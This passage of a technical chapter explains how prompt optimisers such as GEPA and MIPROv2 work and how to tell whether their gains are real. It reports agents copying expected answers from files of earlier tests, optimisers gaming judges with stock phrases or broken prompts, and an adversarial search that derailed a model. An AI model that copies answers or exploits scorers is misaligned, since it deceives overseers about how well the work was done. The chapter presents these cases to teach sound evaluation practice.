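MIPROv2, a later DSPy optimiser, searches for instructions and demonstrations together. It follows the same outline as MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced. It first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for every step. A proposer model then reads summaries of the data and the program's code, along with some of the bootstrapped examples, and writes several instructions for every step. Finally, a Bayesian search looks for the best combination.

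The search handles credit assignment statistically. It scores a combination on a small batch of examples, records the result and uses all the results so far to choose the next combination. Its sampling rule, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, divides past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest, and favours a choice $c$ with a high ratio

$$\frac{\ell(c)}{g(c)}$$

where $\ell(c)$ is roughly how often $c$ appears in the high-scoring group and $g(c)$ how often it appears in the rest. Suppose that after 20 trials, the shop's third query instruction appears in four of the best five and in three of the other 15. Its ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, so the search will try it more often. From time to time the program scores the leading combination on the full training set, and at the end it returns the best of those. The search can only combine what the proposer wrote at the start. It never learns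 from the results how to write a better instruction.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with five runs each, using Llama 3 8B as the task model and, in most experiments, GPT-3.5 as the proposer. The table gives average test scores in percent for five of the tasks.

| Task | Starting program | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
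| HotpotQA with rules for the answer's form | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| ScoNe (logic with nested negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Heart disease, yes or no | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

MIPRO had the highest average on five of the seven tasks, and its lead was significant on four. Demonstrations usually raised scores more than instructions did, except where the form of the answer depended on rules that a few examples could not convey. On the heart disease task, the starting program scored far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so the scorer may have rejected many of its replies because of their format. The demonstrations may have fixed the format rather than improved the diagnosis.

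### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces an optimiser called Genetic-Pareto. Like ProTeGi, it asks a proposer model to rewrite a prompt after looking at results. It tackles credit assignment by showing the proposer the execution trace, a record of every step's input, reasoning and output, including the results of any tools.

In each round, GEPA picks a program from its pool and runs it on three training examples. A feedback function returns a score and an explanation, such as a compiler's error message. GEPA then picks one step of the program, in rotation, and the proposer rewrites that step's prompt. If the new program does better on the same three examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on every validation example. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the program with the highest average validation score.

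The "Pareto" part concerns which program to rewrite next. Suppose the shop's pool holds three programs, scored on five validation messages.

| Program | Late parcel | Double charge | Lost receipt | Wrong size | Return from abroad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

GEPA drops B because A does at least as well on every message and better on one. It keeps C, the only program that can handle a return from abroad, although a search that kept the two programs with the highest averages would discard it. GEPA then picks A or C at random, with probability proportional to the number of messages on which each has the best score. A has the best score on four messages and C on two, so A has a two-thirds chance and C one third. Rewriting C may preserve its rule about foreign returns while fixing the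 rest. An optional merge step can also combine programs with a common ancestor, taking the prompt for one step from one program and the prompt for another step from the other program.

With Qwen3 8B on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best program and 5.1 for keeping the top four. Its weakness is that when answers are random, a program can stay in the draw because of one lucky answer to a hard message.

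### Against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO generates several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. They gave GRPO 24,000 scored runs of the program per task and GEPA between about 1,800 and 7,100, which roughly matched MIPROv2's budget. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B.

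| Task | Test set | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 300 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 300 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 221 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (exact rules about form) | 294 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30, five times each | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
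| LiveBench mathematics | about 120 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

GEPA gained an average of 9.6 points across the six tasks, compared with 3.7 for GRPO and 2.6 for MIPROv2. On GPT-4.1 Mini, where the comparison did not include GRPO, GEPA gained 12.2 points, TextGrad 6.1 and MIPROv2 5.6.

The paper gives one score for each method and task, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the optimisation were repeated. Gains of 17 and 20 points on 300 questions are far too large to be sampling error. But GEPA's lead over the starting prompt on IFBench is only about five items, and AIME has only 30 problems, so the strong evidence is for programs that search in several steps. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback also listed the documents the program still had to find. MIPROv2 used only scores, so some of GEPA's advantage on these tasks probably comes from better information about the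 intermediate steps, which someone had to label.

The comparison with reinforcement learning also depends on the budget and settings. GRPO barely improved the score on HotpotQA after 24,000 runs of the program, although Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings by hand. In most of their experiments, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, but on a two-step version of HoVer, the gap between the two methods was similar when GRPO trained all the weights. GRPO scored higher on AIME, where the program was a single prompt.

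Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, looking for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions for an AIME problem, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the replies ended with the placeholder from the format instruction, "<final answer>", instead of a number. This is brittleness in following the format, and it is little evidence of how well the model could still do the mathematics.

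### Later tests of GEPA

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* tested GEPA on two newer models run on local hardware. On 250 mathematics problems from MATH-500, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. On 500 HotpotQA questions, GEPA helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt. This is consistent with the 20-point gain on Qwen3 8B, because the later test gave the model ten paragraphs, including the two it needed, so there were no search queries to improve.

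The two gains in mathematics also seem to have different causes. The new prompt mainly led DeepSeek to give more complete answers in a form that the scorer could read, whereas Qwen got more answers right.

GEPA also needs enough scored runs, because every program that joins the pool has to be scored on the whole validation set. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that within 1,000 scored runs, GEPA could attempt 38 to 45 rewrites with 16 validation examples, 14 to 16 with 64, and only 3 to 5 with 256. A small validation set allows more attempts but makes the choice among them less reliable.

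*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which presents a rival to GEPA, reports that 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a budget of 250 returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. With a budget of 1,000, only 5% did, and the average score was 4.8 points higher. Returning the starting prompt wastes the budget but does no harm, whereas MIPROv2 always returns a rewritten prompt, which may be worse than the original.

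### A deep-research agent

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, applied GEPA to an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. One prompt governs an orchestrator, which plans the work and writes the report, and another governs a researcher, which does the searching. GPT-5.4 ran the agent and GPT-5.5 proposed the rewrites. The reward for a report was

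$$R = g\,(w_1 L + w_2 S + w_3 F + w_4 N)$$

where $g$ is 0 if the answer is wrong, $L$ measures whether the cited pages exist, $S$ whether they are relevant, $F$ whether they support the specific claim and $N$ whether the numbering is correct. Smaller GPT models judged relevance and support.

GEPA had 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 240 scored runs. The training, validation and test sets had no topics in common. On the 500 test tasks, the mean reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The new prompts did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Lumer and colleagues then repeated the search twice.

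| Search | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 |

All three test gains were significant, which is better evidence than a single search can provide. The validation gains were larger each time, as expected after choosing the best of several candidates on 24 tasks with imperfect judges.

Most of the improvement was in the citations. In a sample of 200 test tasks, the support score rose from 0.53 to 0.62, while the share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. The new prompt told the agent to put the answer first, to cite one source per claim and to check that the page supported it. The largest losses occurred when answering first made the agent commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged, because a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero. Many of the smaller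 losses may be due to randomness in the agent and the judges.

Nearly half of the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers and sources. GEPA's standard request to the proposer may have encouraged this, since it calls for "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task". The answers did not seem to help even on the 24 training questions. The reward on those questions rose by 0.090, about as much as on new topics, and the agent got 92% of the answers right with either prompt. A modest benefit could have gone unnoticed with so few questions, and the agent could already find most of the answers by searching. Lumer and colleagues conclude that memorised answers did not inflate the validation score. Such inflation was already unlikely, because the validation and training tasks covered different topics.

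They also tested how much the feedback mattered. Scores on 120 test tasks rose by an average of 0.075 when the proposer saw a separate explanation for each part of the reward, but fell by 0.021 when it saw only the total. They ran only two searches per setting, but the finding fits GEPA's design. A total of 0.6 could result from a broken link or an unsupported claim, which need different edits.

### Experts against optimisers

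An automated search that beats a one-line prompt may not beat a prompt written by an expert. *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts* (2026) compares expert-written prompts with basic DSPy prompts and with the ones GEPA produces from them. The optimiser had labelled data and the expert did not, so the comparison partly measures the effect of having labels. An expert who could score drafts on the same examples might do better, and a team without labels could not run GEPA.

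Optimisers tend to improve a prompt less when it is already good. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a reviewer model checks the work of an agent that calls tools. Starting from a hand-written reviewer prompt, GEPA raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.5% on one part of a tool-calling benchmark and from 87.6% to 90.4% on another. The prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599. In a pilot for *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, neither GEPA nor a second optimiser improved on a carefully written starting prompt.

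Lumer and colleagues asked whether a person could have written their agent's new rules. They removed the memorised answers from GEPA's prompt and tested what was left on 100 tasks. This "hand-written recipe" gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. They conclude that writing down the rules captures most of the improvement, but the 95% interval for the recipe's gain runs from −0.011 to 0.106, so the recipe may not have helped at all. More importantly, the recipe came from the optimiser's own output, so the test shows that people can read and reuse the rules, but not that an expert would have thought of them.

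### Agents that extend their own instructions

An agent can also keep a file of lessons, adding to it as it works and using it in later tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agent Workflow Memory both store such lessons outside the model. SkillOpt applies the idea in a more controlled way, before the agent goes into use. It maintains a skill document, a text file placed before the agent's input. After each batch of training tasks, an optimiser model reads the successes and failures and proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if the score on a separate selection set rises, and it keeps a record of rejected edits so that the optimiser doesn't propose them again.

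SkillOpt's inventors reported that their method was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software they tried. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* found much less benefit. The table shows changes in points, measured by word overlap with the right answer for HotpotQA and by accuracy for MATH-500.

| Model and task | Selection set | Test set |
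|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | +15.6 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | +6.0 | +3.6 |

Each selection set had at most 100 examples, and SkillOpt had tried 20 edits on the three for which the paper gives a count. The Qwen result on HotpotQA is the most worrying, because a gain of 15.6 points looks convincing. The test also compared the skill document and its surrounding text with a prompt that had neither, so the accepted edit may not account for the whole loss.

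Instructions that keep growing cause other problems. In the first search by Lumer and colleagues, GEPA's fourth rewrite had the highest validation reward, 0.874. Two further rewrites made it longer, one bringing the orchestrator's prompt to 3,261 words, but scored lower, at 0.805 and 0.840. Even the version they kept made the agent use about 32% more tokens per question in a small test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the instructions grew so long that the proposer's requests no longer fitted within a limit of 8,192 tokens. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) trims GEPA's prompts afterwards, keeping the shortened versions with the best trade-off between length and validation reward.

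Stored facts can also go out of date. Lumer and colleagues point out that if the test examples are as old as a memorised answer, the answer will keep scoring well after the fact changes. They suggest testing regularly on fresh examples about other subjects and checking the prompt for specific names and figures. These checks matter even more for an agent that writes its own notes during live use, because it usually has no labelled examples to help it reject a bad note before relying on it.

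## Checking that an optimised prompt is better than the original

A prompt optimiser returns the candidate with the highest score, and that score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose the online shop tries 20 new prompts on its 200 messages, and all of them are just as good as the old one. Each measured gain has a standard error of about 2.7 points, as in the earlier comparison of two prompts. If the 20 errors were independent, the highest gain would be 1.87 standard errors above zero on average, so the shop would see a gain of about 5 points from a prompt that is no better.

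In practice the errors are correlated, because the shop compares every candidate with the same score for the old prompt. If the old prompt was unlucky on these messages, all 20 gains look too large together, and over many test sets this shared luck averages out to zero. Only the luck of the individual candidates makes the winner look better than it is. If each prompt contributes an independent error of the same size, that error is $2.7/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.9$ points, and the best of 20 appears to gain

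$$1.87 \times \frac{2.7}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

Similar candidates tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure further. The table shows how the apparent gain grows with the number of equally good candidates.

| Candidates | Independent errors | Same starting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 6.8 points | 4.8 points |
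| 1,000 | 8.8 points | 6.2 points |

Scoring the winning prompt on new messages removes this bias, because the prompt was not chosen for its score on them. But the bias comes back if researchers run several optimisers, score all the resulting prompts on one test set and report the best score. They then need to know how large a gain chance alone would produce.

### Estimating the gain from chance

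Marchenko and Somov estimate it with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new test sets by resampling the existing one:

```
repeat 4,000 times:
    draw test examples at random, with replacement
    for each of the N prompts:
        compute its gain over the starting prompt on these examples
        subtract its gain on the real test set
    record the largest of the N results
chance gain = average of the recorded values
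```

Suppose three prompts gained 3, 1 and −1 points on the real test set, and gain 4, 3 and −2 points in one resample. Subtracting the real gains from the resampled ones leaves 1, 2 and −1, and the program records the largest, 2. The subtraction removes any real advantage and leaves only noise. Scoring every prompt on the same resampled examples preserves the correlations between their errors. In this test, called White's Reality Check, the p-value is the share of recorded values at least as large as the best observed gain, here 3.

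In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in real searches by tuning prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The winning prompt's score on the examples used to pick it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score, depending on the subject and search method.

Part of that difference may be a real advantage. The reference is a weighted average over a shortlist of prompts, and a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so a good winner should beat it. The paper also includes a better comparison, in which the winner is picked on half of the examples and scored on the other half, and the results are averaged over ten random splits. The winner's original score exceeded that average by 0.7 to 0.9 points. A team with too few examples for a separate test set can also use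 repeated splitting.

### Gains for the weakest group

Marchenko and Somov used their bootstrap to test a more ambitious claim, that optimisation helps the group of examples on which a model does worst. They used Gemma 3 12B as the task model and collected prompts from optimisers including APE, ProTeGi, EvoPrompt and GEPA. They added 11 versions of the starting prompt that differed from it only in the rule for unsure cases. They calculated balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) for each group and took the lowest value. The table gives gains in this lowest value, in percentage points.

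| Benchmark | Groups | Prompts | Best gain | Chance gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 8 identities mentioned | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI (contradictions between sentences) | 10 genres | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 6 languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than would be expected from chance alone, and none significantly raised balanced accuracy over the whole test set. However, 31 significantly changed the model's accuracy on whichever label it handled worse; 14 raised it and 17 lowered it. They made the model more or less likely to call a comment toxic, which trades missed toxic comments for false alarms or the reverse.

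Chance is a bigger problem when prompts are compared on their weakest group, because each group contains only a fraction of the examples and a different group may score lowest in another sample. On all three benchmarks, the chance gain was about three times as large for the weakest group as for the whole test set. Marchenko and Somov also divided the MultiNLI examples into random groups while keeping the model's answers the same. With one group, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts had a significant gain, but with ten groups none of them did.

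The same measure can hide a real gain. In the multilingual test, Amharic had the lowest balanced accuracy with the starting prompt, at 72.1%. One of GEPA's prompts raised it to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the lowest-scoring language, so the lowest score across languages rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. With the new prompt, the model caught 85.0% of toxic Amharic comments, up from 59.9%, but raised more false alarms. The prompt scored 5.1 points higher on Amharic than the best of the edits that changed only strictness, so added strictness alone does not explain the gain.

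Four prompts had significant gains on the group that was weakest with the starting prompt. Two of these gains were on Amharic and two were on "verbatim", a MultiNLI genre of magazine articles about language. These are the four prompts whose gains disappeared on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. Each prompt's effect was significantly lower on both of those models than on Gemma, by 3.8 to 9.8 points, although all three models were about equally accurate with the starting prompt. APE's MultiNLI prompt significantly lowered accuracy on both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and GEPA's significantly lowered it on GPT-4o-mini.

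### Which answers changed

Even when an optimised prompt really is better on average, it can fail on examples that the old prompt got right. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) compared each answer before and after optimisation. They had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models in up to three rounds, and from the second round they showed it which answers its previous edit had fixed or broken. The table shows five of their nine comparisons, with gains in percentage points and the number of test answers that changed. The hearsay task asks whether a statement counts as hearsay under US rules of evidence.

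| Task and model | Validation gain | Test gain | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 20.0 | 2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.3 | 23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.3 | 26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Six MMLU subjects, GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 2.0 | 31 | 23 |

On the hearsay task, the number of correct answers out of 49 changed by only one for each model, but 17 individual answers changed for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's new prompt, which set out a careful six-step legal procedure, raised the validation score from 76% to 96%, but on the test set it corrected seven answers and made six correct ones wrong. McNemar's exact test shows a significant gain in only two of the nine comparisons, IFBench (p = 0.013) and PUPA (p = 0.002), both with GPT-4.1 Mini.

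Across 17 rewritten prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples. The validation sets had at most 32 examples, so a few lucky answers could raise accuracy a lot. GPT-5 also received the validation answers that changed and may have written rules to suit those examples.

Some answers would change between right and wrong even if the prompt were not edited. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 IFBench questions, one answer changed in this way, compared with ten after GPT-4o-mini's prompt was rewritten. The two tests started from different prompts, but the gap suggests that most of the ten changes came from the rewrite.

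Telling the optimiser which answers it had broken seemed to make its edits less disruptive. Over five runs of each kind on the hearsay task, an average of 3.1 training answers changed per round with this information and 5.2 without it. Test accuracy still fell by more than 5 points in both cases, so fewer changes did not lead to a better prompt.

### Test examples that leak into the search

Mitra and Mahmud measured how much leaked test questions can raise a score, using an earlier version of their optimiser on 64 hearsay questions. With the starting prompt, the score was 68.8%. It rose to 73.4% after a normal search and to 95.3% after a search in which GPT-5 received the test questions as feedback. They ran each search only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference between the two searches is large, at 14 of the 64 questions.

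A leak can be hard to spot in the finished prompt. Mitra and Mahmud searched the prompts from their main experiments for eight-word sequences that also appeared in the datasets. They found none in 16 of the 19 prompts, and only generic phrases in the other three. This check misses paraphrases. In their instructions to GPT-5, they warn that changing the names in a story is still copying, because the task model can recognise the story.

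Agents can also find the answers on their own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reviewed contracts in a workspace containing the files from earlier tests. The agents opened the files, copied the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 cases. With the same instructions but no access to files, agents scored 68.1%. One faulty test case revealed the copying, because it expected the agents to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation, which no honest reviewer would do. Wahi now deliberately adds an impossible case to each test, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

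### Why short prompts can generalise from little data

With so many ways to be misled, it may seem surprising that a search with a few dozen examples can work at all. Statistical theory offers a partial explanation. Suppose someone writes a list of $K$ prompts before seeing $m$ labelled examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true error $R$ of every prompt on the list is at most

$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

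where $\hat{R}$ is its error on the examples. The number of candidates matters only through its logarithm. With 200 examples and $\delta$ = 5%, the square root is about 12 points for 20 candidates and 16 points for 1,000.

Most optimisers write new candidates as they go, so there is no fixed list. PAC-Bayes theory handles this by giving every possible prompt $p$ a probability $P(p)$ in advance. A language model can supply these probabilities. For a single chosen prompt, a common version of the bound is

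$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A short, ordinary question has a fairly high probability and so a small penalty. A long or strange prompt has a large penalty, because there are so many alternatives of the same kind that one could easily fit the examples by luck. In 2023 Akinwande and colleagues used this approach to get bounds within a few points of the real error on image classification, but they had far more data than most people who tune prompts.

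Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested this approach on a few hundred examples of possible hate speech. They gave the language model a sentence saying the prompt was for detecting hate speech, so that it assigned higher probability to sensible questions about the subject. They then used ProTeGi to search for the prompt with the lowest bound, and compared this with a search for accuracy alone.

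| Goal of the search | Prompt found | $\ln P(p)$ | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A 30-word question about prejudice, groups and intent to harm | −83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Lowest bound | "Is this hate speech?" | −17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% |

With 160 examples and $\delta$ = 10%, the formula above adds 28 percentage points to the training error of the short question and 53 to that of the long one. The long question had a lower training error but a higher test error than the short one, which fits the theory, though the confidence intervals of the two test errors overlap. Even the best bound in the paper, which uses a related formula, guarantees only an error below 46.8%. That limit is informative for so little data, but far too loose for choosing between two good prompts.

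The theory gives no useful guarantee for the long prompts that newer optimisers produce. A GEPA prompt in an earlier example had 1,599 tokens. If the language model gave each token a probability of about 37%, $-\ln P(p)$ would be about 1,600, and reducing the penalty to 10 points would take about 80,000 examples. Such a prompt may still work well on new data, but the only way to find out is to test it.

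### Requirements that nobody scored

A prompt often contains rules that the score doesn't measure, such as a reply format or a duty to cite sources, and an optimiser can rewrite them. Han and Kim (2026) studied the effects in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, using GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad to optimise prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and tests before the main runs.

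The most striking results came from HotpotQA. The starting prompt asked for only a JSON object containing an answer of at most 20 words and the titles of the supporting paragraphs, or "UNANSWERABLE" if the text did not contain the answer. The optimisers' only feedback was how often the answer exactly matched the reference.

By the planned measure, the optimisers made the replies much worse. Exact matches rose by 21 to 34 points, but many replies that had cited valid paragraphs no longer did. After subtracting the replies that improved, the loss was 10.7 to 41.6% of the test items. Violations of the other content rules rose and fell with the citation failures, so Han and Kim looked for a common cause.

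They traced it to the limit on reply length. The new prompts led the model to reason before it wrote the JSON object, and many replies reached the limit of 200 tokens before the object appeared. The study's scoring rule counted a reply with no object as breaking every content requirement that applied. Such replies accounted for 98.4% of the new citation violations. Han and Kim then ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The table gives percentages, and a negative citation loss means an improvement.

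| Measure and token limit | Start | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JSON object, 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| No JSON object, 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact matches, 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Exact matches, 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Net citation loss, 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net citation loss, 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

Raising the token limit moved MIPROv2 from last place to first among the optimisers, even though the prompts were unchanged. The optimisers had also searched under the 200-token limit but still selected these prompts, presumably because reasoning added more correct answers than the limit cut off.

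The one violation that remained with the higher limit was putting reasoning before the JSON object, which happened in 26 to 62% of replies under the new prompts, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt. A program that searches the reply for the object could still use these replies, but one that accepts only JSON would fail. Reading the new prompts would have given little warning, because the key phrase of each requirement was still there in 61 of 63 cases across the two question-answering tasks.

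Han and Kim also tried to prevent violations during the search. When they rejected every candidate that broke more requirements than it repaired, only the starting prompt was left on HotpotQA, so they lost the whole gain. When they gave no credit for answers that broke a rule, GEPA's and TextGrad's prompts became more compliant but their accuracy fell by 6 and 14 points respectively, and MIPROv2 returned its starting prompt. On this task, a higher token limit solved most of the problem without lowering accuracy. The large effects appeared only on HotpotQA, and not on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test.

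### Prompts that exploit the scorer

A search can also raise the score by exploiting faults in the scorer. Wahi reports a case in which an optimiser was rewriting the instructions for a judge of code quality to bring its 1-to-5 ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the whole marking guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The software that read its replies then filled in a 3 for everything. On average, 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program therefore selected the broken prompt, and only a human check caught the mistake.

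In another of Wahi's cases, the optimiser added an instruction to an agent's prompt to begin every explanation with stock phrases that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. A labelling error that marked a contract as compliant when it lacked the required tax clauses did more harm. The agent lost points for reporting the missing clauses, so the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from its prompt. These are one engineer's reports from small test sets, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

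It can be hard to tell whether an optimiser is exploiting a test or taking a sensible precaution. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses the term "prompt hacking" for changes that make a test easier to pass without serving the user's request. One task asked for at least 50 sentences, and the optimiser TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. The new instruction still satisfies the request and leaves a margin for error, but it rules out other lengths that the user would have accepted. A language model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts as hacks and 37% of those from PrefPO, the paper's own optimiser. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so the absolute rates are probably too high.

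*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* tested GEPA on scorers with deliberate faults. In one task, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own links. The judge read the criticism before marking the links, so the model could score higher by claiming that every link was valid. Across three such tasks, GEPA generally raised the faulty score while the quality of the answers fell. The winning prompts usually described the trick in plain words, and deleting those lines improved the answers again.

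In most of these runs, the proposer was explicitly asked to look for exploits, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often an ordinary search would find one. It does show that reading a prompt can reveal a trick that a score hides. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds that the effect of a small change in text can be hard to predict even when the change is easy to see. The prompts in Han and Kim's study are an example, since they still told the model to write only JSON.

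### A checklist

1. Set aside the test examples before the search starts. Keep them, and near copies of them, out of everything the optimiser or an agent can read.
2. Score the starting prompt and the chosen prompt on the same test examples, and run the starting prompt twice to see how many answers change by chance.
3. Count every prompt compared on the test set. If the reported prompt is the best of several, give the chance gain for that number beside the observed gain.
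4. List the answers that went from right to wrong, and decide whether any of them matter more than the average gain.
5. Check each requirement in the original prompt separately. Use the parser and token limit of the real product, and report how many replies it cut off or could not read.
6. If the prompt has to serve several groups, report the change for the group that was weakest at the start as well as the new lowest score.
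7. Read the whole prompt for copied examples, deleted rules and instructions that help only with the scorer. Remove anything suspicious and run the test again.
8. Have people mark a sample of answers from both prompts, without telling them which prompt produced which answer.
9. Include at least one case that no honest answer can pass, and investigate a perfect score.
10. Run both prompts on a second model before describing the gain as an improvement for the task in general. In Marchenko and Somov's study this cost less than $2.50 per benchmark.

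## Moving a prompt to another model or a newer version

Few teams keep one model for long, because cheaper models appear and providers retire old versions. A team that switches has to decide whether to keep its prompt, edit it or search again. The results so far have been discouraging. Four prompts tuned to help Gemma's weakest groups lost their gains on two other models, and AutoPrompt's unreadable prompts lost more than half of their advantage. Readable prompts aimed at a whole task have transferred better, but how well they transfer varies a great deal with the task, the old and new models, and the contents of the prompt.

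### Three scores on the new model

To test transfer, researchers optimise a prompt on one model, the source, and run it unchanged on another, the target. They need two more scores on the target for comparison: one for the starting prompt $p_0$, and one for a prompt $p_T$ that the same optimiser has found on the target itself. With $p_S$ for the moved prompt and $A$ for accuracy on the target, the share of the available gain that survives the move is

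$$r = \frac{A(p_S) - A(p_0)}{A(p_T) - A(p_0)}$$

If the shop's starting prompt scores 70% on a new model, the moved prompt 74% and the prompt optimised on the new model 80%, then $r$ is 0.4, because the moved prompt achieves 4 of the 10 points gained by optimising on the new model. $r$ is negative if the moved prompt scores below the starting prompt, and it can exceed 1 if the search on the new model finds a worse prompt than the moved one.

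Shi and colleagues report all three scores for GPT-4.1, using prompts that their optimiser GRACE found on DeepSeek-V3. The table gives accuracy in percent on the five BIG-bench Hard tasks.

| Task | Starting prompt | Moved from DeepSeek-V3 | Optimised on GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising geometric shapes | 43.0 | 52.0 | 94.5 |
| Finding translation errors | 72.9 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Recognising sarcasm | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
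| Recommending films | 75.0 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| Average | 74.3 | 80.2 | 93.8 |

On average the moved prompts kept 30% of the available gain, ranging from 77% for films to 17% for shapes. On reasoning about beliefs, the moved prompt reduced the number of right answers by 18 out of 400. Someone who compared the moved prompts only with the starting ones would see a healthy average gain of 6 points but miss the other 14 that were available. The true shortfall is probably a little smaller, because the way Shi and colleagues choose which test result to report makes the prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 look better than they are.

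### Six optimisers and eight models at chess

The chess study by Lesort and colleagues, from October 2026, covers many more combinations. It uses 1,118 Lichess puzzles rated 400 to 2,800, half for training and half for testing. Each puzzle takes one to five moves. The model sees each position separately and solves the puzzle only if it finds every reference move. The strongest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 55% and served only as the proposer.

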